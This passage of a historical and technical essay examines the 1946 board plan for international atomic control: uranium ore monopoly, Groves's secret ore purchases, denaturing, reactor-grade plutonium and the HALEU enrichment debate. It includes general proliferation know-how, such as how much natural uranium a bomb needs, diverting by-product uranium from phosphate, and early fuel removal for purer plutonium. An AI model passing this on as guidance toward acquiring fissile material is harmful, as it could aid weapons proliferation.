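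Blackett's other objection, as the Spectator reviewer summarised it, was that the Soviet Union, unlike the United States, had much to gain from atomic power, and that an international authority might seriously interfere with its development. Under the board's plan, a country could use the power from any production reactor on its soil and could bid for safe power plants that it would run itself. Blackett still had a point, because a country that wanted ten production reactors for its industry might get only two if ten would upset the strategic balance. Its licensed plants would also depend on fuel from an authority it did not control.

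In Washington, some of the resistance came from mining interests. One executive warned Baruch that an international employer would upset wages. A member of Baruch's team raised a more difficult case, in which a country's economy depended on mining that produced uranium as a by-product. The board's plan let the authority sell by-products, but here uranium would be the by-product, and the authority would acquire a major national industry by taking over the mine. If the authority leased the deposit instead, the country would keep ownership, but the authority would still run the mine. Baruch's team preferred to license private mines, and in December 1946 the UN commission's first report stated that international ownership of mines was not mandatory.

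The board expected readers to call the idea too idealistic and too radical. It replied that they should ask what the alternatives were, and that it had found "no tolerable answer". This is a fair challenge to anyone who preferred a ban with inspectors, but it doesn't show that governments would accept the authority. Oppenheimer seems to have had doubts. According to Hancock's account of their April meeting, he considered the system "entirely incompatible with the present Russian system" and wanted to make an honourable proposal to find out whether the Russians were willing to cooperate.

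## Control of uranium ore and the belief that it was scarce

The board wanted the authority to take over raw materials before anything else. It argued that nobody can start a chain reaction without uranium, and that rich ore occurs in few places, so an international body could realistically find and control it. The first claim, from physics, has held up for eighty years, but the second, from geology, was in doubt within ten. Later accounts often merge the two into a single belief that uranium was scarce.

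### What the board claimed

The board was confident that only the heaviest nuclei carry enough electric charge to split easily. It therefore rejected a popular idea, which the press had attributed to a high official, that scientists would soon extract atomic energy from common materials such as clay. The board agreed that this would make control vastly more difficult. Thorium was no alternative to uranium because it needs uranium to drive its reaction, and the board did not expect further discoveries to supply one.

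The report was much more cautious about geology. It accepted that uranium and thorium occurred "with relative abundance throughout the world" and thought it clear "that many sources beyond the known supplies will be discovered". It claimed scarcity only for high concentrations. It said it was "apparently the view of the authorities" that these occurred only under very special geological conditions, which "would seem to mean" that the international authority had a fairly limited area to survey. None of the five consultants who wrote the report was a geologist, and the wording suggests that they were passing on other people's expertise. The chapter on international rivalry is less careful and states as fact that rich sources occurred in relatively few places compared with oil.

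According to Nuclear Policy 101, people in 1946 thought uranium extremely scarce, and the board therefore assumed that a power industry would have to run largely on plutonium. This is a fair account of what people believed about rich ore, but it is too strong for uranium in general. The scientific panel that had advised the War Department thought that neither the supply nor the cost of the "fundamental active materials" would significantly limit atomic power, and the board quoted this with approval. But the panel could have expected ore to be short and still been optimistic about power, because reactors that turn uranium-238 into plutonium can get many times more energy from each tonne of ore.

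An international monopoly on uranium ore was worth attempting because nobody could make a bomb without uranium. The amount and location of the ore determined what the monopoly would require, and whether controlling ore could make elaborate inspection unnecessary elsewhere, as the board hoped. Plentiful ore would ease the competition for uranium that the board feared, but it would also make the monopoly harder to keep.

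### Whether fusion offered a way round uranium

The board wrote that "we may very well never learn" to reproduce the sun's fusion reactions on earth. It explained that they need temperatures of many millions of degrees, and that the sun's enormous gravity keeps the hot matter from flying apart. On 1 November 1952, the United States set off a fusion device at Enewetak, a Pacific atoll, with a force of about ten megatons, some 500 times that of the Nagasaki bomb. A fission bomb supplied the heat and pressure, and the fuel burned before it could disperse.

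The board's sentence is defensible if read literally, because it said only that nobody could *maintain* such reactions in the foreseeable future, and an explosion does not maintain a reaction. But most readers in 1946 would have concluded that fusion had no bearing on weapons. Oppenheimer knew that it did, because Los Alamos had studied a fusion bomb during the war. The board acknowledged that it had left some facts out of its report for security reasons, and this may have been one of them.

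Even so, the hydrogen bomb still depended on uranium, because it needs a fission trigger. Most of the energy of the 1952 device also came from fission, in a mass of natural uranium around the fusion fuel. But the hydrogen bomb increased the damage that could follow if a small amount of material escaped control, because a country would need far fewer hydrogen bombs than fission bombs to influence a war.

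A large particle accelerator can supply the neutrons needed to turn thorium into uranium-233 without using any uranium, and in principle a fusion machine could too. In the early 1950s the US Atomic Energy Commission feared a shortage of ore and paid for work at Livermore, California, on an enormous accelerator that could make fissile material this way. It dropped the project after prospectors found plenty of ore in the American West. No country is known to have made a bomb's worth of material with an accelerator, and the electricity alone would be very expensive. This exception to the board's view that uranium is indispensable has so far made no practical difference. For power, *Uranium 2024* (2025), from the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, still takes that view without qualification, describing every form of fission power as impossible without uranium.

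### Groves's attempt to corner the market

While the board was designing an international monopoly, General Groves, a member of the committee that supervised the board, was secretly running a monopoly for the United States and Britain. His staff had begun with a survey, the Murray Hill Area Project. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014), they went through tens of thousands of documents, mostly in foreign languages, and compiled information on more than fifty countries. In June 1944 the American and British governments set up the Combined Development Trust, with Groves as chairman, to buy ore and mineral rights. That year it bought about 1,560 tonnes of uranium oxide ore from the Belgian Congo. By the time Groves resigned from the Trust in 1947, he had put $37.5 million into a special account exempt from the usual audits, according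 to Wikipedia's *Manhattan Project feed materials program*.

On 3 December 1945, Groves (1945) reported the results to Robert Patterson, the Secretary of War. He divided the world's uranium according to how hard it would be to exploit, and estimated how much of each kind lay within the Trust's group of countries:

| Uranium | Trust group | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Output of countries already producing | 97% | 3% |
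| Large, lower-grade deposits open to early commercial development | 60% (South Africa) | 40% (Sweden) |
| Large, low-grade deposits usable in ten years or more if cost is no object | 35% (United States and India) | 65% (Soviet Union and Argentina) |

Groves called the figures rough, but they show the Trust's share falling as the ore gets poorer. He judged Soviet resources far inferior and thought they would probably stay in the ground "unless costs of production are completely disregarded". High costs were a poor safeguard, because Stalin's government urgently wanted a bomb and was willing to disregard them. Groves saw no possibility of controlling all the world's uranium and thorium.

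His best-known forecast was that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, while American intelligence thought 1953 the most probable date, according to War on the Rocks' *Industrial Hubris*. He based his forecast on doubts about Soviet industry as well as a shortage of uranium. In a June 1948 magazine article, according to *Industrial Hubris*, he argued that the Soviet Union would need at least a decade even with the complete blueprints, and noted that the Oak Ridge diffusion plant alone had required 12,000 construction drawings. The Soviet test of August 1949 therefore counts against his view of Soviet industry at least as much as his view of Soviet uranium deposits.

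But he was wrong about the ore as well. Soviet teams took roughly 100 tonnes of uranium oxide out of Germany in 1945, close to the 100 tons that Groves had assumed was the minimum working stock for an atomic project. Most of the first newly mined ore came from East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Groves had mentioned neither country in his letter, although the mountains along their border, between Saxony and Bohemia, were among Europe's oldest mining districts. Central Asia also had promising deposits, but the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History describes those in Tajikistan and Kazakhstan as so isolated that the infrastructure would take years to build. By 1948 the Soviet Union was mining enough for industrial-scale work. East Germany went on to produce more than 200,000 tonnes of uranium before its mines closed.

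This history is stronger evidence against a boycott than against the board's plan. The Trust was trying to keep ore from a country that had its own deposits and occupied territory with more. The authority would have had geologists inside Soviet territory, with the government's consent. But the boycott must have made that consent harder to get. Stalin knew something of the Trust's work from Donald Maclean, a Soviet agent at the British Embassy in Washington. A plan that began with foreigners surveying Soviet ore would have looked suspicious to Moscow when the plan's sponsor was secretly buying up ore in other countries.

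### The discoveries of the 1950s and the present record

Prospectors found much more uranium once governments paid them to look. The US Atomic Energy Commission began guaranteeing prices in 1948. In 1952 the geologist Charles Steen found a rich deposit in Utah, and South African gold mines began to recover uranium from their waste. Prospectors found very large deposits near Elliot Lake, Ontario, in 1953. By 1958 suppliers were offering the Commission so much ore that it was limiting its purchases. The board had expected new sources, but not so many that a short list of places to watch would be inadequate.

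The current figures come from the "Red Book", a survey published jointly by the Nuclear Energy Agency and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body. Its "identified" resources include both well-measured ore and ore that geologists infer from good evidence. At the start of 2025, identified resources recoverable for less than $260 a kilogram came to more than 8.1 million tonnes, according to World Nuclear News' *Red Book confident on uranium resources to meet future growth* (2026). The world's 418 operating reactors need about 64,500 tonnes a year, according to Campbell's *IAEA reports uranium resources adequate to meet growing nuclear fuel demand* (2026), so these resources would last about 125 years at the present rate, or less if the industry grows. The previous edition warned that total demand could exceed identified resources by the 2080s or the 2110s, depending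 on the scenario, according to ANS's *Latest Red Book stresses need for boosts in uranium development* (2025).

Commercial uranium ore is still concentrated in relatively few countries, as the board thought. Australia, Kazakhstan and Canada held 52 per cent of identified resources in 2023, according to Antena 3's *Cursa globală pentru combustibil nuclear se mută în Africa*. An authority that controlled the mines in a dozen countries could therefore dominate the supply of reactor fuel. This control would be less effective at preventing bombs, because a bomb needs so little uranium.

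### Does abundance defeat an ore monopoly?

The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb. A tonne of natural uranium contains about seven kilograms of uranium-235, and an enrichment plant typically leaves a good part of that behind, so a bomb-maker would need about six tonnes of natural uranium. The world's mines produced 61,924 tonnes in 2024, according to World Nuclear News, which is more than six tonnes an hour. If the authority ran all those mines and could account for their output to within one part in a thousand, its books could still be wrong by 62 tonnes a year, enough for ten bombs. A large lawful industry therefore makes theft harder to notice, even without secret mines.

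Ore too poor to mine commercially adds to the problem. Some Swedish shale contains about 300 grams of uranium per tonne, so six tonnes of uranium would take at least 20,000 tonnes of rock, which a small quarry could dig in a few months. Sweden mined such shale at Ranstad in the 1960s. Many countries have similar rock and could do the same if they were willing to bear the expense.

By-product uranium is harder still to control because the mine already has a lawful purpose. Phosphate rock, the raw material for most phosphate fertiliser, often contains around 100 grams of uranium per tonne. In the 1980s Iraq recovered about 100 tonnes of uranium at a fertiliser plant at Al Qaim, as inspectors learned after the Gulf War of 1991. The board's rule that nobody else may mine uranium does not fit this case well. If the authority took over every phosphate mine, it would own much of the world's fertiliser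 supply. If it left the mines to their owners, it would have to check that nobody had added a uranium extraction unit, which is close to the inspection of lawful industry that the board wanted to avoid. The board expected the authority to keep studying how to recover uranium from low-grade materials, but didn't say who would own those materials.

Seawater is the weakest practical objection to controlling uranium ore, though in theory it is the most sweeping. The oceans hold more than four billion tonnes of uranium, some 500 times the Red Book's total, and no authority could close off access to them. But each tonne of water contains only about three milligrams, so to collect six tonnes of uranium, a country would have to extract all of it from nearly two cubic kilometres of water. Researchers have recovered small amounts with absorbent materials, but mining is still far cheaper, and a government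 with access to shale or phosphate would have little reason to turn to seawater.

The monopoly would still have been useful, because the board's plan didn't depend on controlling all uranium. Any unlicensed mine would be a breach, so the authority only had to find it. Poor ore makes mines easier to find in one respect, because a bomb-maker has to dig and treat more rock for each kilogram of uranium. The crash programme in East Germany employed more than 100,000 people at its height, which was impossible to hide from anyone who could visit. Groves and his allies couldn't visit, so they had no good idea how much uranium the Soviet Union was extracting. The board's plan would have given the authority's surveyors that access.

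The authority could not rely on new mines being slow to develop, because a determined government might move faster than a commercial company. The Soviet Union took about three years to go from a severe shortage to enough ore for its programme. A new uranium mine can take 15 to 20 years to develop, according to Xataka's *El mundo tiene uranio suficiente para la expansión nuclear*, but that figure is for commercial mines and includes time spent waiting for investors.

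On balance, abundant uranium makes an ore monopoly more expensive but still possible, provided surveyors can go wherever they need to. Elaborate inspection would still be needed at later stages, although the board had hoped that controlling ore would make it unnecessary. If a few tonnes of uranium can leave a fertiliser plant unnoticed or be lost in a rounding error, the authority has to rely mainly on controlling enrichment plants, reactors and reprocessing plants, which are fewer than the possible sources of ore and harder to replace. Governments later made much the same choice. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons kept their mines, and the IAEA's full accounting rules begin only once uranium is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel.

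## Denaturing and the search for fuel that cannot be used in weapons

Under the board's plan, the authority would have leased reactor fuel to national governments, and some of their power stations would have held enough fissile material for a bomb. The board relied on denaturing, which meant adding another isotope of the same element, to make this risk acceptable. The term comes from the alcohol trade, where manufacturers spoil industrial spirit to stop people from drinking it. That precedent gave some reason for doubt, since bootleggers during Prohibition had hired chemists to purify the spirit again.

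Denaturing has worked much better for uranium than for plutonium. Uranium-235 diluted with enough uranium-238 is no use in a bomb until someone enriches it again. Plutonium-240, almost certainly the isotope the board had in mind for denaturing plutonium, makes a bomb harder to build but not impossible.

### Why the added isotope must be of the same element

Chemists separate substances by how their atoms react, which depends on their electrons. If the authority had spoiled its fuel with iron or boron, a competent laboratory could have dissolved the mixture and extracted the fissile material. Isotopes of one element have the same number of electrons, so they stay together through ordinary chemical processing, and only a plant like those at Oak Ridge can separate them. Plutonium would be even harder to separate than uranium, because plutonium-239 and plutonium-240 differ in weight by less than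 half a per cent.

The added isotope also has to interfere with a bomb more than with a reactor. This is possible because a reactor only has to sustain a steady chain reaction, and most power reactors run on fuel that is about 95 per cent uranium-238. A bomb has to multiply the reaction within about a millionth of a second, which is far more demanding. The board believed that denatured fuel would lose nothing essential for peaceful purposes.

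### The March claim and the April statement

In March 1946 the board wrote that no known method could turn denatured material into an effective explosive without removing the added isotope. The isotopes were secret, so the board did not name them, and readers outside the Manhattan Project could not check the claim.

The plan got most of its security from the authority's monopoly of mines, enrichment plants and plutonium reactors, but the press emphasized denaturing. Time quoted the board's sentence on denaturing, called it the "heart & soul" of the report, and wrongly said that the plan's effectiveness depended on it. The mistake is understandable, because without denaturing the board could not have classed any large power reactor as safe, and nations would have kept little beyond tracers and small research reactors.

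After consulting the State Department, General Groves gathered a group of scientists to discuss how much safety denaturing could provide. The twelve who signed the resulting statement of 9 April were well qualified to judge. Glenn Seaborg was a co-discoverer of plutonium, Hans Bethe had headed the theoretical physics division at Los Alamos, and Manson Benedict had led an important division of the company that designed the Oak Ridge diffusion plant. But they were hardly independent. All twelve still worked for the Manhattan Project or advised it, and two of them, Oppenheimer and Thomas, had written the report they were explaining. Another signer, Lieutenant Colonel John Ruhoff, headed the group that handled declassification. The scientists prepared several papers, and the State Department (1946) published one that it could release without endangering security.

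In it, the scientists said that control based only on denaturing could not provide adequate safety, and pointed out that the board had never claimed it could. They estimated that a government would probably need between one and three years to undo the denaturing, because it would have to build plants to separate the isotopes and then process enough material for a significant number of bombs. If the plants already existed, it would take some months. Without "reasonable assurance" that there were no such plants, they thought it unwise to count on denaturing to provide even a year's delay.

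The board had estimated that making a small number of bombs from one diverted power reactor would take two or three years. The April range starts lower, but the added condition matters more than the change in the numbers. Denaturing had looked in March like a property of the fuel, which an official could confirm by taking a sample. The new condition made its value depend on what else the country had built, so before relying on denatured fuel for a year's delay, the authority would have had to satisfy itself that the country had no hidden enrichment plant, even hundreds of miles from the reactor.

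The scientists conceded that denaturing would sometimes only reduce a weapon's effectiveness "by a large factor", but they did not say which material they meant. Judging by what the government disclosed later, it was almost certainly plutonium.

### Uranium and the value of dilution

Uranium dilution is easiest to understand as the amount of uranium that accompanies each kilogram of uranium-235. The figures below ignore losses in the enrichment plant.

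| Material | Share of uranium-235 | Uranium that contains 1 kg of uranium-235 | Unwanted uranium-238 already removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 0.7% | about 140 kg | none |
| Typical power reactor fuel | 4% | 25 kg | 83% |
| Upper limit for low-enriched uranium | 20% | 5 kg | 97% |
| Typical weapon material | 90% | 1.1 kg | all |

In the last column, the goal is 90 per cent enrichment. Most of an enrichment plant's effort comes early in the process, though the effort is not exactly proportional to the weight of uranium-238 removed. Ordinary reactor fuel therefore needs much less further work than natural uranium, and fuel just below 20 per cent needs very little.

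Dilution is still a real barrier for anyone without an enrichment plant. Dilution much like the denaturing the board imagined has also been useful for disarmament. After the Cold War, Russia and the United States blended down more than 650 tonnes of highly enriched uranium for use in power stations, according to an article by Harold Feiveson, Frank von Hippel and two colleagues in the American Physical Society newsletter Physics and Society (2015). To bring one tonne of 90 per cent uranium down to 4 per cent, a plant has to mix in about 26 tonnes of natural uranium. Utilities then buy the diluted uranium and use it up as reactor fuel.

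Both countries had enrichment plants and could have reversed the dilution before the fuel went into a reactor. They had little reason to, because each was reducing its arsenal and kept large stocks of weapon material. The programme therefore gives little evidence of how well dilution would restrain a government that had an enrichment plant and wanted its first bomb.

### What the Manhattan Project knew about plutonium

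Reactors make plutonium-240 along with plutonium-239, so nobody has to add it. The longer the fuel stays in the reactor, the more of its plutonium-239 absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240. Producers of weapon material therefore take the fuel out early. The US government defines weapon-grade plutonium as containing no more than 7 per cent plutonium-240. Fuel normally stays in a power reactor for several years, and about a quarter of the resulting plutonium is plutonium-240. This plutonium is usually called reactor-grade.

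Plutonium-240 nuclei split spontaneously, releasing neutrons, about 40,000 times as often as plutonium-239 nuclei, according to *Reactor-Grade Plutonium and Nuclear Weapons* (Jones, 2018). A stray neutron can start the chain reaction in a bomb too soon and make the explosion much smaller than the designers intended. Los Alamos discovered this problem in the spring of 1944, when it received its first sizeable plutonium samples from an experimental reactor at Oak Ridge. In July the laboratory abandoned the plutonium bomb it had been designing, and in August it reorganised to develop a different kind.

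Jones traces the belief in denatured plutonium to this episode. The reasoning was that if a little plutonium-240 had ruined one design, a lot of it might ruin all of them. But within a year the laboratory had built a new bomb that worked despite containing some plutonium-240, first in New Mexico and then at Nagasaki. Two official memoranda of 1945 dealt with the risk of the bomb going off too early. According to one, even then the Nagasaki bomb would have exploded with a force of about one kiloton. Jones puts the lethal area of such an explosion at about 30 per cent of that of the Hiroshima bomb.

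Oppenheimer directed the laboratory, so he must have known the substance of this estimate. The board's sentence about denatured material is defensible only because of the word "effective", since an air force that expected 20 kilotons might well call a one-kiloton bomb a failure. Such a bomb might still destroy the centre of a town. An ordinary reader in 1946 could hardly have guessed this, and the scientists' April phrase about a large factor did not make it much clearer.

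### From secrecy to the disclosure of the 1962 test

The US government did not officially acknowledge the plutonium-240 problem until 1961, when it released a wartime history of Los Alamos that left out the percentages. In 1970 J. Carson Mark, the director of the laboratory's theoretical division, warned that people had "dangerously exaggerated" the idea that plutonium-240 could make plutonium harmless, but gave no details.

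The question became urgent when governments began to trade in reprocessing plants. Japan bought one from France in 1971, France agreed in 1974 to sell one to Pakistan, and West Germany agreed in 1975 to sell one to Brazil. India had exploded a plutonium device in 1974. German officials defended their sale by claiming that weapon-grade plutonium could contain no more than 2 per cent plutonium-240. The United States had been using a higher share in its bombs since 1949, according to Jones, but had not published the figure.

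In September 1976 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter and his research team, which included Jones, found the two memoranda from 1945 among declassified papers. When the government's energy research agency learned that Wohlstetter meant to publish, it first tried to reclassify the memoranda, then decided to act before he published. In November Mark and Robert Selden, of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, gave a series of briefings explaining that reactor-grade plutonium could be used in weapons. On his last slide, Selden called the concept of denatured plutonium "fallacious". This account comes from a member of Wohlstetter's team, who gives the team much of the credit, but Selden's conclusion is on record whatever prompted the briefings.

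The following July, the government disclosed that it had exploded a device made with reactor-grade plutonium in 1962. The Department of Energy released a few more facts in 1994, in *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium*. The test took place underground in Nevada, Britain had supplied the plutonium under a 1958 defence agreement, and the yield was less than 20 kilotons. The department withheld the exact yield and the quantity and isotopic composition of the plutonium because the information might help other countries build a bomb. It also explained that American weapons do not use reactor-grade plutonium because it is much more radioactive. Factories would need expensive remote handling, and the finished weapons would expose the people who looked after them to more radiation.

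A committee of the National Academy of Sciences came to a similar conclusion in 1994. It judged that even a Nagasaki-type bomb loaded with reactor-grade plutonium would yield at least one or a few kilotons, and that more advanced designs could yield more. The IAEA also inspects both reactor-grade and weapons-grade plutonium. Olli Heinonen, a former head of its inspectorate, writes in a foreword to Jones that some have urged the agency to treat the two grades differently. The agency's staff consulted the states that have nuclear weapons and did not think this wise.

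### The case for doubting the official account

The physicist Alexander DeVolpi does not accept that the 1962 test settled the matter. He complained in Physics and Society that the government had released much less about this test than about most of its thousand or so others. He suspected that the plutonium was purer than labelled, or that officials had overstated how well the device performed. He cited the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, for the claim that at least 85 per cent of the plutonium was plutonium-239.

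DeVolpi also argued from the behaviour of governments. No state with nuclear weapons appears to have stocked its arsenal with reactor-grade plutonium. Britain had plenty and never used it for weapons. In the 1980s the United States considered spending billions of dollars on a plant to purify such plutonium, which it would have had little reason to do if the impure material worked just as well. DeVolpi thought that critics of nuclear power, among them the physicist Amory Lovins, had for decades predicted a spread of nuclear weapons that did not happen.

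Jones (2013) noted in *1962 Nuclear Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium* that the test seemed to settle the argument, but ironically its details had become some of the most disputed points in it. In his later book, he argued that a government with a choice will always prefer weapon-grade plutonium, but a country that has only reactor-grade plutonium may have to choose between an inferior bomb and none. Jones reports that Sweden and Pakistan both once planned to use reactor-grade plutonium in weapons, although neither did.

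Part of the dispute over the 1962 test is about definitions. Heinonen uses "reactor-grade" for anything above 7 per cent plutonium-240, while Jones puts an intermediate "fuel-grade" between weapon-grade and reactor-grade. If the World Nuclear Association is right, the plutonium in the test contained at most 15 per cent plutonium-240, about twice the limit for weapon-grade and well below what a modern power reactor produces. The test would then be fairly weak evidence about today's spent fuel. But the Department of Energy also based its conclusion on a large database of other tests and on its ability to predict how weapons perform. Outsiders cannot check this other evidence, and DeVolpi's complaint about it is fair.

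DeVolpi accepted that a state might in theory get a nuclear explosion from reactor-grade plutonium, and that one kiloton would cause terrible destruction. His argument about arsenals shows only that military planners want reliable weapons they can store safely. The board needed the stronger claim that a government which seized its leased fuel could not use it in a bomb at all without a separation plant. The board was wrong about this, as both the official findings and DeVolpi's concession indicate.

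Plutonium-240 is also a weak safeguard because the operator of a power reactor decides when to remove the fuel. If the fuel comes out early, its plutonium contains much less plutonium-240, though the operator loses some electricity and has to buy more fuel. Inspectors may notice the unusual schedule, but nothing in the fuel prevents early removal. The board had defined a safe activity as one that stays safe whatever its operator decides, and ordinary reactor plutonium does not meet that definition.

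### Thorium and diluted uranium-233

Thorium alone cannot provide the barrier that plutonium lacks, despite some engineers' hopes, because chemists can separate the uranium-233 from the thorium that produced it. Designers can deal with this by putting uranium-238 into the fuel from the start, so that a chemist who extracts the uranium gets a mixture of the two isotopes. Specialists call this a denatured thorium cycle. In 1998, analysts at Oak Ridge proposed 12 per cent uranium-233 as the equivalent of the 20 per cent limit for uranium-235.

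But the uranium-238 itself turns into plutonium, which chemists can extract. A core with less uranium-238 makes less plutonium, but its uranium-233 is more concentrated and so more useful in a bomb. A designer can balance the two risks but can't eliminate both, and the separation plant remains a danger whichever material it extracts.

Thorium fuel also produces a little uranium-232, whose decay products give off penetrating radiation. According to Sorensen's *Thorium Research in the Manhattan Project Era* (2013), Seaborg recognised during the war that this would be a serious problem for anyone making weapons. Sorensen, who favours thorium as an energy source, treats the contamination as a fatal flaw for weapons. His history suggests another reason why uranium-233 never became important. By 1945 Los Alamos had a working plutonium bomb, and plutonium had the great advantage that a reactor could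 make it from natural uranium. The United States did explode a device containing uranium-233 in 1955, so the radiation was a reason to prefer other materials but did not make uranium-233 unusable.

### The international evaluation of 1977 to 1980

President Carter ended commercial reprocessing in the United States and tried to persuade other countries to do the same. In October 1977 his government convened the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, a joint study of whether fuelling reactors differently would make weapons harder to obtain. Dozens of countries took part, including several that intended to keep reprocessing.

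The participants finished in February 1980 without finding a fuel cycle that technology alone could secure against a government determined to build a bomb. They thought that technical measures could do more to prevent theft by small groups, and that inspections and international institutions mattered more for restraining states. The distinction makes sense for denatured uranium, because thieves would have no enrichment plant and could not make a bomb from diluted fuel. Governments, which had worried the board, may already have a plant or be able to build one.

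The study's conclusion also suited nearly everyone who had signed it, because countries with reprocessing plants could keep them and the United States could press for stricter inspections. Even so, later research has given little reason to reject the conclusion.

### Plutonium-238 and the 2006 partnership

In 1980 an article in the journal *Nuclear Technology* proposed plutonium-238 as a denaturant. This isotope gives off a lot of heat as it decays, and the hope was that enough of it would make a bomb unworkable. Operators could raise its share of the plutonium by adding neptunium to fresh fuel. Günter Kessler, a retired scientist from the Karlsruhe research centre in Germany, has argued that a weapon is technically impossible above a certain share of plutonium-238. DeVolpi cites his work with approval, but Mark and the National Academy committee thought that weapon-makers could manage the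 heat of ordinary reactor-grade plutonium.

Kessler's argument is stronger for plutonium that contains much more plutonium-238 than power reactors normally produce. The IAEA exempts plutonium that is at least 80 per cent plutonium-238, a material used to power spacecraft, from safeguards. But adding more of the isotope also makes reactor fuel hotter, more radioactive and more expensive to manufacture, which conflicts with the board's requirement that peaceful users should lose nothing essential. The 1980 proposal also did not take into account that neptunium can itself be used in weapons. Half of the plutonium-238 decays in about 88 years, so the protection would slowly weaken. According to Jones, no country has adopted any of these schemes.

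The United States returned to the problem in 2006 with the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership. President George W. Bush's administration wanted to resume reprocessing with methods that would leave the plutonium mixed with other heavy elements from the used fuel. The mixture would be more radioactive than pure plutonium and harder to steal. But mixing is a weaker barrier than true denaturing, because chemists can separate different elements. A state with its own reprocessing plant would have the skills to do this.

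The partnership collapsed in 2009, according to Power Magazine's *Nuclear Recycling Has Reached a Prime Moment* (2026). Interest in American reprocessing has since revived. In an April 2026 assessment, the Energy Innovation Reform Project, a think tank near Washington, argued that the old obstacles to reprocessing, including the risk of proliferation, had changed enough to justify a national commitment. One of the assessment's three authors works for the reactor company Oklo and is designing its commercial recycling plant at Oak Ridge, so the assessment is better read as an argument for the industry than as an independent finding.

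### The dispute over fuel just below 20 per cent

The board never said how much uranium-238 would make uranium safe. International practice later settled on a limit of 20 per cent uranium-235. Uranium at or above that level counts as highly enriched and directly usable in weapons, and uranium below it counts as low-enriched. A bomb needs more and more material as the uranium becomes more dilute, but nothing changes abruptly at 20 per cent. The limit marks roughly where officials decided that a bomb would be too unwieldy to worry about.

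For decades the exact limit made little difference to power stations, because their fuel contains less than 5 per cent uranium-235. Many of the small reactors that companies now want to build would use high-assay low-enriched uranium, or HALEU, which contains between 10 and 20 per cent. The US government has spent billions of dollars to encourage its production.

In June 2024, Kemp, Lyman and colleagues argued in *Science* that the practical limit for weapons lies below 20 per cent enrichment. The Union of Concerned Scientists, where Lyman works, puts the level of concern at about 12 per cent and believes that many of the proposed reactors could contain enough HALEU for a weapon. Kemp and Lyman's three co-authors included Richard Garwin, who had helped design the first hydrogen bomb, and von Hippel. In 2015 von Hippel and his colleagues had expressed the standard view in *Physics and Society*,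 writing that uranium below 20 per cent could not be used in weapons without further enrichment. By 2024 his view had changed.

Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, found the argument unconvincing in several respects. They also objected to the remedy, a civilian enrichment limit of 10 or 12 per cent. They thought the limit must be set by weighing the risk of weapons against the value of the reactors that a lower limit would rule out, and that the *Science* article had almost completely dismissed that value. The American Nuclear Society (2024), which represents more than 10,000 people in the field, raised its own concerns in an open letter that September.

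The two sides could agree about the cost of a lower limit and still disagree about whether HALEU could be used in a weapon. Kemp's team worked from published information, and the calculations that might settle the question are presumably secret. The public was in much the same position in April 1946, when it had to take the word of scientists who could not give their reasons. Critics of HALEU have one argument that needs no secret information. A country with even a modest enrichment plant could turn fuel at just under 20 per cent into weapon material much faster than it could ordinary reactor fuel, because nearly all the unwanted uranium-238 has already been removed.

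Jill Hruby, then head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after American nuclear weapons, gave the official reply to the article on 2 January 2025 in a letter to *Science*, which the NNSA (2025) reproduced on its website. *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025), from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, which von Hippel co-founded, reports that she listed the type of reactor and the fuel's enrichment level, quantity and form as important factors, and that the agency would ask for an assessment of the risks. Energy Central's *Nuclear industry, academics duel over HALEU and weapons* quotes her as favouring "risk-informed and adaptive approaches", which sounds more like judging each reactor separately than changing the limit for all of them.

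Hruby's approach is close to the board's, whose test for licensed installations also combined the quantity of fissile material with its quality. Under that test, a very small reactor on 19 per cent fuel could pass where a large one would need supervision. But a single percentage is easier to enforce, since inspectors can measure it and governments have less to argue about. Meanwhile, the US government has continued to distribute the fuel. World Nuclear News' *Radiant and NASA awarded US HALEU allocations* (2026) reports a third round of conditional allocations in July 2026, for a NASA mission to Mars and a small reactor for the US Air Force.

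### How much time denaturing buys

Denaturing uranium delays its use in weapons by roughly the time a government needs to build an enrichment plant and run the fuel through it. In April 1946, the scientists estimated that this would take one to three years with a plant like the one at Oak Ridge. Centrifuges, which are smaller and more efficient, have since made hidden plants more plausible. If the government already has a plant, the delay falls to months at most. Denaturing is therefore most useful in countries without enrichment plants, and only while inspectors or intelligence agencies can establish that they have none.

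Plutonium-240 adds little delay to making a weapon. Intense radioactivity and the need for a reprocessing plant protect the plutonium in used fuel, but most of that protection is gone once somebody has separated the plutonium. Jones estimates that Japan would need three to five years to make weapon-grade plutonium in a new military reactor, but only days or weeks to convert the reactor-grade plutonium it has already separated into metal for bombs. He had argued for restrictions on civil plutonium for most of his career, and the shorter estimate assumes that suitable facilities are ready. Even if the conversion took ten times as long as he estimates, it would take less than a year. In 2017 the world's civil stock of separated plutonium was about 290 tonnes, enough for about 36,000 weapons at the IAEA's planning figure of eight kilograms each.

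This weakens the board's list of safe activities more than the scientists admitted in 1946. The board had hoped that nations could run about half of a large atomic power industry, much of it on denatured plutonium. If plutonium cannot be denatured, those reactors belong among the dangerous activities. Reactors that burn diluted uranium have a stronger claim to be safe, but some of their uranium-238 turns into plutonium as they run. A modern 1,000-megawatt station discharges more than 200 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for about 25 bombs by the IAEA's figure. The authority could have licensed such a station only if it kept reprocessing for itself and took back the used fuel, or watched that fuel for as long as it stayed in the country.

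## Danger signals and warning time

When a government breaks a promise not to build atomic bombs, its neighbours need to find out while they can still do something about it. The board thought that its division of atomic work would give them this warning almost automatically. Barnard and colleagues did not set out the reasoning as a formal argument, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. A country that wants a bomb has to mine uranium and then enrich it or make plutonium in a reactor, unless it takes the material from someone who has already done so.
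2. Only the authority may lawfully do these things.
3. Anyone else who does them is in breach, whatever purpose they give.
4. Other governments will learn of the breach soon after it begins.
5. The violator will still need a long time to finish a usable weapon.
6. The other governments will use that time to respond.

Physics supports the claim about uranium, and a treaty could make the activities unlawful. The other claims are predictions about what other governments would see, how long they would have to respond, and what they would do.

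### What a ban on the act itself adds

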